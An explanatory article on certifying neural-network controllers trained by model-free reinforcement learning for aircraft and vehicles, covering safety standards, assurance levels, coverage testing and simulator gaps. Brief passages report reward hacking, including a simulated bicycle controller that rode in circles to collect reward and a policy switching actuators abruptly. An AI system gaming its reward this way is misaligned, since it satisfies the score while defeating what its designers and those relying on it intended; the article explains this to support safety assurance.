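# Assurance standards for controllers trained by model-free reinforcement learning in aircraft, vehicles and robots

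## What is a model-free learned controller, and when is it safety-critical?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. Researchers have used the method to play games and to control drones, robot arms and cars. In these machines, the trained program works as a controller, which reads the sensors and sends commands to the motors, brakes or control surfaces. Engineers call the machine under control the plant.

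If a controller's failure could hurt someone, its manufacturer has to show beforehand that it is safe enough. Regulators and industry standards specify what kind of evidence this takes and how much. Engineers call this evidence and the work of gathering it assurance. The standards were developed for parts that wear out and programs that people write line by line. Nobody writes the rules inside a learned controller, so some of the usual kinds of evidence don't apply to it. How much this matters depends on how the controller was made and what it is used for.

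### State, action, reward, return and policy

A small neural network might control an aircraft's elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. Engineers train the network in a simulator and then freeze it, so its parameters never change after installation. Fifty times a second, the network receives sensor readings and outputs an elevator angle.

Similar machines have flown. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a network in simulation, then used it to control the roll and pitch of a 3.8 kg flying wing at 50 commands a second, with no further learning in flight. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) used a single network to control the throttle and all the control surfaces of a small drone, also at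 50 commands a second, bypassing the autopilot.

The *state* is the situation at one instant. For the elevator network, it might consist of seven numbers: pitch angle, pitch rate, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), airspeed, the gap between actual and desired pitch, a running sum of that gap, and the last command. Strictly, these are only the part of the state that sensors can measure. Sensors can't detect a gust until it moves the aircraft, which is why Bøhn and colleagues gave their network the last ten sets of measurements, not just the newest. The *action* is the elevator angle.

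After every step the simulator hands out a *reward*, a number that a designer's formula computes from the state and the action. Bøhn and colleagues used a very plain one. For pitch, the network earned 0.5 whenever the aircraft was within 3 degrees of the target and another 0.167 whenever it was rotating slower than 4.3 degrees a second, with the same again for roll. The *return* adds up the rewards over a whole practice flight, or episode, and gives later ones less weight:

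$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that determines how much future rewards count in training. At 50 steps a second, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward two seconds ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Van Hamersveld and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 0.999, which gives that weight to a reward twenty seconds ahead.

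The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the function that maps states to actions, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. It has the same role as a control law in ordinary control engineering. Training searches for the $\theta$ that gives the highest average return.

A reward formula only approximates what the designers want, so a policy can score well through behaviour they would reject, which is known as reward hacking. For example, if the formula rewards only accurate pitch, the best-scoring policy in the simulator may be one that keeps switching the elevator abruptly from one limit to the other. Bøhn and colleagues point out that such switching can be optimal in simulation but wear out real actuators. They added separate terms to the training objective that favour smooth output.

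### How a policy improves from samples

A model, in this field, is a function that predicts the next state from the present state and action. A model-free method neither builds one nor consults one. It works from recorded experience alone. The best-known example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced and which *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks among the most popular algorithms of its type. It repeats a short cycle:

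1. Run the current policy and record what happens. During training the network puts out an average elevator angle and a spread, and the computer draws the actual command at random from that bell curve. Without the spread the policy would never try anything new. Many simulated aircraft can fly in parallel.
2. Work out which commands turned out better than expected. A second network, the value function $V$, predicts the return from each state. The quantity $\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ measures the surprise at one step, and a weighted sum of the surprises that follow gives the command's *advantage*, $\hat{A}_t$.
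3. Adjust the parameters so that commands with a positive advantage become likelier in the states where they occurred, and commands with a negative advantage less likely.
4. Throw the recordings away and start again with the adjusted policy.

The distinctive part of PPO is a limit on the adjustment. Let $\rho_t(\theta)$ be the probability of a recorded command under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. PPO maximises

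$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the recorded steps. Suppose the policy happened to draw two degrees of up-elevator in a gust, and the aircraft settled sooner than the value function had predicted. The advantage is positive, so training makes that command likelier. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once the command is 20% likelier than before, and the optimiser has no reason to push further. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty whenever an update has moved a probability the wrong way.

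The limit strongly affects how well training works. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. It fell to −0.39 with no limit, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. Van Hamersveld and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.05 for their drone.

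The average in the formula matters for safety because a state that was rare in the recordings has little effect on the parameters, and a state that never occurred has none. The trained network will still output an elevator angle for an unrecorded state, without any indication that the angle is a guess. The PPO results therefore concern only the stability of training, not whether the controller behaves safely in rare conditions.

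When training ends, the team can remove the random spread. Bøhn and colleagues set it to zero for flight, so their network always gave its average output. A frozen network on suitable hardware can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, notes in its glossary that the first certification efforts in aviation concentrate on such models. The network is also small. Schulman and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units, and an elevator network of that shape, with seven inputs and one output, has 4,737 adjustable numbers. An inspector could print them on a few dozen pages but would learn almost nothing from reading them.

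### Model-free learning still leans on a model

A conventional design starts with equations for the aircraft's motion. The engineer simplifies them around steady flight and chooses a control law whose behaviour they predict. The usual choice is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds terms proportional to the present pitch error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Each term has a gain that the engineer can interpret. The engineer can also calculate from the equations how much extra delay would make the loop start to oscillate.

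Model predictive control keeps the model on board and uses it at every step to search for the best sequence of commands over the next stretch of time. The designer can write limits, such as a maximum angle of attack, directly into the search. Model-based reinforcement learning is similar, but the program learns the model from data. One quadcopter project that Bøhn and colleagues describe needed very little data to learn its model, but the planning took so much computation that the aircraft had to stay in constant contact with a computer on the ground.

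A model-free policy avoids that computation, and Bøhn and colleagues ran theirs on a fraction of the computing power aboard. It also copes with behaviour that simplified equations leave out. But it is harder to assure. A reviewer can compare a model with flight data, whether an engineer wrote it or a program learned it, and can read a limit written into a search. Model-free training produces only a policy, so the reviewer has neither to check. Bøhn and colleagues list the lack of safety guarantees and the difficulty of stating operating constraints among the main reasons control engineers have been slow to adopt the method. Constrained training tries to put such limits back into the learning.

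The term "model-free" describes the learner, but training usually happens in a simulator, which is itself a model. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, attribute this to the amount of experience that training needs and the danger of collecting it on real hardware. Schulman and colleagues trained for a million steps per task. At 50 steps a second, that would take five and a half hours of flight on a real aircraft, starting with a policy that acts more or less at random.

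Such a simulator is built with conventional engineering. The one in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves the equations of motion in steps of 0.04 seconds. It adds sensor noise, steady wind of 3 to 5 metres a second, random gusts and a control delay, and it randomly varies the aerodynamic coefficients to allow for errors in them. Varying the simulated aircraft in this way, which is called domain randomisation, should produce a policy that works across a family of possible aircraft and so may work on the real one.

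The controller still depends on the accuracy of its simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), an early attempt at the elevator problem, states that its simulation only approximates the true environment. Bøhn and colleagues built their simulator from wind-tunnel measurements and computed airflow, but when they compared it with recorded flight data they found significant errors, especially in the pitching moment, which the elevator exists to control. The simulator also exaggerated the twist that the propeller exerts on the airframe. The network learned to counteract this exaggerated twist, so the real aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right.

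A simulator's omissions also affect the policy trained in it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues chose not to model flight beyond the stall, the point at which the wing loses lift, and instead gave the policy a penalty for approaching it. This was a sensible simplification, but it left the policy with no trustworthy experience of a stalled aircraft. Engineers call the difference between simulator and machine the simulation gap. Because of this gap, any claim about a policy that rests on simulated flights also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

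### Criticality comes from the job

Whether a controller is safety-critical depends on the harm that follows when its function fails, not on any of these properties. A neural network that adjusts the cabin lighting is therefore not safety-critical, although a steel cable that moves a rudder is.

In aviation, engineers use a functional hazard assessment to find out whether a system is safety-critical. They list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or did the wrong thing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the procedure for large aeroplanes in its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The assessment takes place early in a project, and the failure conditions it identifies for the whole aeroplane do not depend on how anyone builds the function. Imrie and colleagues apply the same principle in their assurance method for reinforcement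 learning, where the system-level safety requirements given to a learned component must not assume a particular technology.

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity. Conditions in the lowest class have no effect on safety. A *minor* condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. A *major* condition reduces margins or increases workload significantly, and may cause injuries. A *hazardous* condition may kill or seriously injure a small number of people, or overload the crew so much that they can't be relied on. A *catastrophic* condition causes two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Any condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing is generally classed as catastrophic.

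Now put the elevator network through the assessment twice.

A network has full authority over an airliner's pitch if it sits between the pilot's controls and the elevator and nothing can overrule it. It could fail by sending no command (a loss of function) or a wrong one (a malfunction), and a malfunction is often more serious (Rushby 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). If the network commanded full nose-down elevator two hundred feet above the runway, just after take-off, the crew would have only a few seconds to react and no other way to raise the nose. This failure condition is catastrophic, so the FAA requires that no single failure can cause it and that it be "extremely improbable", meaning a likelihood on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

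Suppose the controller only advises the pilot. The actuator is disconnected, and the same output, from the same 4,737 numbers, goes to a cockpit display as a suggested pitch. If the suggestion vanishes, the pilot flies on the other instruments with slightly more work. If the display shows a dive at two hundred feet in clear weather, the pilot can see the ground and ignores the suggestion. The FAA lets applicants count the crew's ability to notice and respond to a failure as an alleviating factor, and on that basis the failure condition is minor.

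The low rating has to be justified, though. The FAA gives credit for pilot action only if the crew can detect the problem in time and deal with it without exceptional skill or strength, and it does not accept such action as a substitute for sound design. It also considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible, so the justification has to rely on judgement and simulator trials. In Europe, CS 25.1302, part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules for large aeroplanes, requires equipment used by the crew to behave predictably and let them intervene. A learned adviser could fail the predictability requirement even if its advice is good on average.

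The main difficulty is plausible errors. A busy pilot approaching a runway in cloud may well follow a suggestion that is two degrees too low, and an assessor who took that case seriously would rate its severity well above minor. Assumptions about pilots have already failed in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, when crews did not respond to a malfunction as the manufacturer's assessment had supposed. After those crashes, the US Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the FAA to emphasise documentation of pilot response times in the 2024 circular.

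Many designs fall between the two cases. A team might let the network move the elevator by only a few degrees, or fit a switch that lets a safety pilot take over at any moment, as Bøhn and colleagues did. Imrie and colleagues say that the requirements for a learned component depend on how much control it has over the system, which for a car can range from partial to full. The surroundings also matter, because a 3.8 kg aircraft over an empty airfield can do little harm whatever its elevator does.

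### Assurance levels and what their numbers mean

The severity class determines the assurance level, which is how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the function. Aviation has five development assurance levels (DALs), from A, the most demanding, to E, which has no safety requirement. The full-authority network is assigned DAL A, and the advisory one DAL D.

Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event on the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), exposure to situations in which it could arise (E1 to E4), and controllability (C1 to C3), which is how well the driver or others could avert the harm. The maximum on all three gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, and each step down on any factor lowers the result by one level. When severity and exposure are at their maximum, a steering policy whose worst error almost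 any driver could correct (C1) is rated ASIL B, but the rating rises to ASIL D if nobody is at the wheel (C3).

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs). ISO 13849, commonly used for machinery such as industrial robots, has Performance Levels (PLs) from a to e.

| Scheme | Level | What leads to it | Failure-rate target per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
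| Aviation | DAL A | Catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ or less |
| | DAL B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| | DAL C | Major | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| | DAL D | Minor | 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| | DAL E | No safety effect | None |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | ASIL D | S3, E4 and C3 | Below 10⁻⁸, random hardware failures |
| | ASIL C | One step below the maximum | Below 10⁻⁷, random hardware failures |
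| | ASIL B | Two steps below | Below 10⁻⁷, random hardware failures |
| | ASIL A | Three steps below | None |
| General (IEC 61508, continuous operation) | SIL 4 | Greatest risk reduction needed | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| | SIL 3 | | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| | SIL 2 | | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| | SIL 1 | Least risk reduction needed | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Machinery (ISO 13849) | PL e | Serious injury, frequent exposure, hard to avoid | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
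| | PL d | | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| | PL c | | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | PL b | | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| | PL a | Slight injury, rare exposure, easy to avoid | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

*What’s the difference between a SIL and a DAL?* (2014), by Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, warns that the aviation and automotive levels are not equivalent, so DAL A cannot simply be matched with ASIL D. The rates also measure different things. The aviation figure is the average probability of one failure condition of the aircraft, from all the failures that contribute to it, while the automotive figure counts only random faults in the electronics.

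According to the FAA, the figure of one in a billion flight hours goes back to British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided by a hundred to get 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Rushby derives the same figure from the total hours flown by a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If none of a hundred failure conditions is ever to happen in that time, each must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

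The calculation works for things that break at random, because engineers can measure how often a relay or a processor fails and combine the rates. The FAA confines the numbers to hazards that are "statistically controllable", and it does not accept the 10⁻⁹ figure on its own if experience suggests that the failure can occur. A programming mistake, however, is present in every copy from the first day, and life-testing components will not reveal its rate. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and for these it relies on development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and remove errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. For software the usual route is DO-178, an industry document that lists objectives for each level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance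 Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts it as a means of compliance, meaning one approved way to show that a design meets the law.

DAL A and 10⁻⁹ thus appear in the same row of the table because both follow from the classification "catastrophic", but neither measures the other. Manufacturers objected when EASA proposed to list the levels alongside the probabilities as safety objectives, and EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017) records their comments. Airbus rejected the idea that assigning a level is a safety objective, and Boeing feared that readers would infer a link between a failure's probability and its DAL. EASA withdrew the text but maintained that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a degree of confidence in the process, such as DAL A.

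The translation from targets to software objectives is still open to question. Rushby calls it a conundrum that the targets are failure rates while the objectives all concern correctness, with more of them at the higher levels. He favours the answer that extra evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. That reading is coherent, but it makes the value of the process depend on how well each activity exposes mistakes. Aviation has decades of experience to draw on for hand-written code, but no comparable record for learned policies.

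A frozen policy makes the same kind of mistakes as a program. The elevator network always returns the same angle for the same readings, so an error in its parameters can go undetected through years of flying until the readings that trigger it occur. Redundancy, aviation's standard defence against breakdowns, does not help here unless the channels differ. One commenter on EASA's proposal noted that a single development error can defeat several identical systems even though nothing has failed. Three computers running the same network will keep working if one processor fails, but they will all send the same wrong command to the elevator.

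## Which requirements of existing standards does a learned policy resist?

Duplicate computers do not protect against a design error, so aviation relies on development assurance, which engineers carry out using two industry documents. ARP4754B covers the aircraft and its systems, including how to decide what each system must do and how rigorously to develop it. DO-178C, the current edition of DO-178, covers the software inside those systems. Both assume that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before a system goes into operation. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined that assumption for the FAA in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, where they asked how a controller that keeps learning in flight could meet each objective of DO-178C.

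A frozen elevator network is an easier case than theirs, but at DAL A it still has trouble meeting many of the same objectives. The advisory version requires much less evidence. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) explains that DAL D may require assurance only for the top layer of software requirements, while from DAL C upwards the objectives cover every layer.

### From requirement to parameter

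Under DO-178C, engineers refine requirements in steps. For a conventional PID controller, the system requirement might be to hold the commanded pitch within one degree in moderate turbulence. A high-level software requirement might then be to compute an elevator angle from the pitch error fifty times a second and never exceed 20 degrees. The low-level requirements contain the design: multiply the error by 1.8, add the accumulated error, and stop accumulating when the elevator reaches its limit. A programmer can turn these into code without further design decisions, and a reviewer can check each step against the one above.

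The first two layers of requirements are no harder to write for the network. The third is harder because nobody chose the value of each parameter. The team could write a low-level requirement for every parameter ("multiply this input by −0.37"), and the code would comply. But no reviewer could explain why 4,737 such requirements add up to a controller that holds pitch within a degree, so the unexplained step would only have moved from the code into the requirements.

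Luettig and colleagues propose that in machine learning the training data serve as the low-level requirements, though they add that a gap remains between the stated requirements and the model's actual behaviour. AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020), written by an industry consortium with members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, concludes, however, that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete or unrepresentative.

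DO-178C also requires traceability, which means documented links between the layers in both directions. The downward links show that every requirement has code that implements it. The upward links show that every piece of code serves a requirement, which lets the team find and remove functions nobody asked for.

In the elevator network, almost every parameter affects almost every command. An accurate trace table would therefore link every requirement to all 4,737 parameters, and a reviewer would learn nothing from it. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) likewise concludes that engineers cannot map the parameters in the intermediate layers of learned models to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies drafting a machine-learning standard for aviation, list traceable source code among the assumptions of current certification.

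### Tests and structural coverage

DO-178C testing starts from the requirements. For each one, testers choose normal and abnormal inputs, work out the expected result and compare it with what the software does. They can't try every input, so they group inputs that the software treats alike and try a few from each group. In the PID code, the groups are easy to see because the command is either below its limit or at it.

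A network has no such visible classes. A good result at 3 degrees of pitch error supports a conclusion about 3.5 degrees only if something limits how much the output can change between the two. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest basing classes on that kind of continuity, but they list the method as still to be developed.

After the tests, the team measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement. At DAL B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. DAL A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to give each condition in a decision both values and show that it can change the outcome by itself.

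Suppose the PID code reduces the elevator command if the angle of attack exceeds 14 degrees and the flaps are up. Three tests satisfy MC/DC: one with both conditions true, and two with only one of them true. If no requirement led anyone to test with the flaps down, the coverage report shows that this case is untested. Either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody wanted. The method works because sufficiently detailed requirements contain roughly the same decisions as the code.

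A neural network breaks that correspondence, as a tiny example shows. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In code, each ReLU is a decision with a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that the tests put it on both sides of zero. Let $e$ be the pitch error in degrees, positive when the nose should rise, and let $u$ be the elevator command, positive when it raises the nose. The network has five units:

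$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(e),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(-e),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(e-4),\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(e-5),\quad h_5=\text{ReLU}(e-6)$$

$$u = h_1 - h_2 - k\,(h_3 - 2h_4 + h_5)$$

Suppose the requirement is $u = e$ for errors up to 10 degrees in either direction. With $k = 0$, the network meets it everywhere. Now suppose training left $k = 20$.

| Pitch error $e$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_5$ | Command $u$ | Required |
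|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (tested) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 8 (tested) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 (not tested) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −15 | 5 |

The two tests switch every unit both on and off, so they achieve full MC/DC, and the network gives the correct command in both. Yet it moves the elevator the wrong way for every error between about 4.2 and 5.7 degrees. At 5 degrees, it pushes the nose down hard when it should raise it. The harmless network with $k = 0$ would produce an identical coverage report, because the two networks share the same code and differ only in the value of $k$.

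Full coverage is even easier to reach in practice. Programmers usually write the ReLU once, inside a loop, so one input that leaves some units on and others off covers both outcomes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100%. Schulman and colleagues used a smooth function instead of the ReLU in their PPO experiments, and such a network has no decisions to cover. Researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines of code, but Goodloe considers that measure easy to satisfy and not very meaningful in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*.

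A stricter measure would count every combination of units that can be on together. The toy network has five combinations, and a test in the middle of each would expose the fault. But if the elevator network used ReLUs, its first layer alone, with seven inputs and 64 units, could produce up to about 700 million combinations.

### Unintended function

The faulty behavior between 4 and 6 degrees is unintended functionality under DO-178C, although no line of code contains it. In hand-written software, traceability and structural coverage together expose such functionality. AVSI describes them as the basis for claiming that the software does what the requirements state and nothing else. For the network, tests can support the first part of that claim, but traceability and structural coverage no longer support the second.

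The loss also affects the system level. The safety assessment and arguments for redundancy both rely on development assurance in place of a failure rate for software. Designers may also combine independent parts with lower assurance levels to reach a higher one, but Luettig and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet show that two learned models are independent. The alternative would be to put a failure probability for the network into the fault tree, the diagram engineers use to combine failure rates, but how to calculate that probability is still an open research question.

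### Tools and changes

If a software tool replaces a check that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output, the team has to qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that it works. The companion standard DO-330 defines five qualification levels. The most demanding apply to tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, since these could insert an error. A tool that can only fail to detect an error gets a lower level.

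A PPO training program is among the tools with demanding qualification requirements because it produces the network's parameters. It also depends on a deep-learning library, graphics-processor routines and a simulator. A conventional project typically has only a few tools to qualify, such as code generators and test tools. Teams often avoid qualifying a compiler by testing the code it produces. They could also test the training program's output instead of qualifying the program, but that output is 4,737 numbers that nobody can review.

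Qualification would also establish less than it does for a code generator. A code generator is correct if its code behaves as the input model specifies, but a training program has no equivalent test of correctness. It can run PPO without error and still produce a dangerous policy, because PPO only pushes the average return upwards. The same program also produces different parameters when the random seed changes. Qualifying the training software could usefully rule out bugs in it, but most of the evidence has to come from the finished policy. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, too, prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible.

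Traceability also limits the retesting needed after a change. When a programmer changes a line of code, the team follows the links to the affected requirements and repeats only the relevant tests. If pilots find the elevator network sluggish at low speed and the team retrains it with more slow flights, all the parameters may shift, and behaviour at high speed may change too. The team cannot use traces to determine which tests to skip, so it has to repeat them all.

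AVSI recommends treating every such update as a new product, so engineers would collect data in service, retrain on the ground, then verify and recertify the new version before installing it. Luettig and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the practice of updating learned models often. For a frozen policy, the problem is mainly the effort of retesting. A team can rerun simulated tests overnight, but not flight tests.

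### What a frozen network satisfies easily

Other objectives cause little trouble. The elevator network performs the same 4,608 multiplications for every command, so engineers can set a firm upper limit on its running time. The adaptive controller that Wilkinson and colleagues studied, by contrast, needs varying amounts of time and memory, depending on what it has learned. The elevator network's load is also light for a flight computer, at about 230,000 multiplications a second. Its output is repeatable, and its code is a short loop that needs neither dynamic memory nor recursion, both of which conservative guidelines for safety-critical software prohibit. A network this small can also run on existing avionics, without a new accelerator chip that would need its own approval.

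DO-178C allows a program to read values from a separate file, called a parameter data item, which can hold a learned policy's parameters. The team must show that this file is correct and complete. They can easily show that the file on the aircraft matches the one that left training, but that check doesn't show that the values make a good controller.

Moving the policy from the training computer to the aircraft needs some care, because the two may round numbers differently. Each test of this step, at least, has an expected result, since engineers can feed the same inputs to both versions of the policy and compare their commands. Small differences can build up as the aircraft responds, so engineers should also compare whole simulated flights.

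A team can also avoid most of the difficulties by using machine learning only as a design aid. AVSI describes this approach, in which learning might, for example, find good gains for a conventional control law. Engineers then fix the gains and verify the controller with established methods, including stability margins. However, the controller can do no more than its conventional structure allows, and a team may have chosen a network precisely to exceed those limits.

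### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of this so far would apply to any neural network. Existing work on certifying networks mostly concerns supervised learning, in which each training example is labelled with the right answer. For example, a network that locates a runway in camera images learns from images labelled with the runway's position, and engineers measure its accuracy on other labelled images that they kept out of training.

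Nobody can label a single correct elevator angle for an aircraft in a gust, because a sharp correction now and a gentler one over the next second may both lead to a good flight. Developers therefore cannot report an error rate for individual commands. AVSI lists accuracy as the typical measure for supervised models, and accumulated reward or performance against operational goals for reinforcement learning. Accumulated reward is a poor safety measure, because a policy with an excellent average can still cause a rare disaster.

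The data also behave differently. Supervised training minimises an average error over examples drawn from a distribution $p$. Reinforcement learning maximises an average return over whole flights, or trajectories, $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\left[G(\tau)\right]$$

In the first expression, $\ell$ measures the gap between the network's answer $f_\theta(x)$ and the label $y$. The important difference is that the distribution of flights, $p_\theta$, depends on the policy's own parameters, because each command influences which states come next. As the elevator network learns to avoid high angles of attack, it collects less and less experience of them. If a gust later throws the aircraft into such a state, the network may have to rely on what it learned from a few early flights.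 A retrained policy may visit different states, so the recorded flights of the old version may not represent those of the new one.

Training with proximal policy optimization (PPO) undermines the idea of using data in place of low-level requirements. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) want training data to be representative, relevant, complete and accurate. PPO normally discards its training data. Even if a team saved it, most of the millions of steps would have been flown by earlier versions of the policy that no longer exist.

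Requirements for a controller usually concern a whole flight. For classifiers, researchers often check that a small change to an input does not change the label, which is a property of single outputs. A pitch requirement looks more like this:

$$\alpha(s_t) \le \alpha_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t \le T,\quad \text{where } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t), w_t)$$

The angle of attack $\alpha$ must stay below its limit from every permitted starting state and for every permitted sequence of gusts $w_t$. This property depends on $f$, the behaviour of the aircraft, so nobody can establish it by examining the network alone. For example, a 5-degree command may be harmless at one moment but fatal after three seconds of similar commands. DO-178C covers software, but this requirement applies to the aircraft and software together. Wilkinson and colleagues found the same problem with stability. They recommend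 establishing such properties at the system level, then using analysis, simulation and tests to show that the software preserves them.

### The reward is not the specification

The reward formula does not supply the missing low-level requirement, even though it is short, readable and written by an engineer, because it allows trade-offs that a safety requirement forbids. Suppose a stall subtracts 100 points and a flight lasts 1,000 steps. Compared with a policy that never stalls, a more aggressive one gains an extra 0.01 points per step, or 10 points per flight, but stalls once in twenty flights and so loses an average of 5 points per flight. Training favours the aggressive policy because its average score is higher. A larger penalty lowers the stall rate at which the two policies break even, but it still allows stalls to be offset by gains elsewhere.

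In reward hacking, a controller exploits mistakes in the reward formula itself. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because the goal was far away, they added a reward for riding towards it, but at first no penalty for riding away. The controller learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near the starting point, collecting the reward on each approach and losing nothing on each retreat. If it had lost as much reward for each metre of retreat as it earned for each metre of approach, a full circle would have earned it nothing.

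None of the software checks described above would have caught this, because the training program worked, the network ran correctly, and the score was high. A test of whether the bicycle reached the goal would have exposed the problem. Such a test helps only if its pass criterion comes from the requirements, because a team that grades its policy with the same formula that trained it will repeat any mistake in that formula.

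DO-178C offers a way to review the reward. It requires the team to justify each "derived requirement", meaning one that engineers introduce during design and cannot trace directly to a higher-level requirement, and to report it to the safety assessors. A team could treat each term of the reward as a derived requirement. The assessors might then notice a missing penalty, but their approval of the formula would not show that the policy behaves as intended.

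Finally, a simulator supplies the data. In supervised learning, an inspector can compare a sample of labels with reality. A simulator error, like the exaggerated propeller twist in Bøhn and colleagues' work, affects every flight, and it can pass unnoticed if the team tests the policy in the same simulator. Two policies meant as backups for each other can also have the same flaw if they were trained in that simulator. Luettig and colleagues required all testing in their own case study, a network that identifies the lamps connected to an aircraft's lighting system, to use real data on the target hardware. That is feasible for lamps, but a team has to study an airliner's behaviour near the stall largely in simulation.

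### Gap analyses for cars and aircraft

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay et al., 2017) compared the road-vehicle standard with the way engineers develop learned components. Some of the software techniques that the standard requires still applied and others were easy to adapt, but many depended on code being written as step-by-step instructions. The paper recommended a wider definition of "hazard", explicit coverage of the machine-learning lifecycle, and different requirements for functions that engineers can specify and functions that they can't. It also recommended using machine learning only for individual components, because engineers can't apply most system-safety techniques to a single network that does a whole system's job.

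A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), rewrote individual clauses of the standard. Where ISO 26262 requires software safety requirements, the new version calls for the strongest *partial* specification of behaviour that engineers can write, together with a specification of the data. A partial specification suits the elevator policy well, because a team can forbid nose-up commands above a certain angle of attack even though nobody can list the correct elevator angle for every state. The data specification would have to become a specification of the simulator and the conditions it generates.

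In aviation, AVSI judged existing guidance "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. Goodloe sees the main obstacle as a lack of actionable specifications, by which he means requirements precise enough to check a result against. Nobody has such a specification for recognising a hummingbird in a photograph. He expects established methods to adapt where specifications do exist, as in collision avoidance between aircraft. They also exist for pitch control, where engineers have long written requirements for overshoot, settling time and limits. The elevator policy is therefore a better candidate for these methods than a pedestrian detector. Its main weakness is that nothing links its unreadable parameters to the specification.

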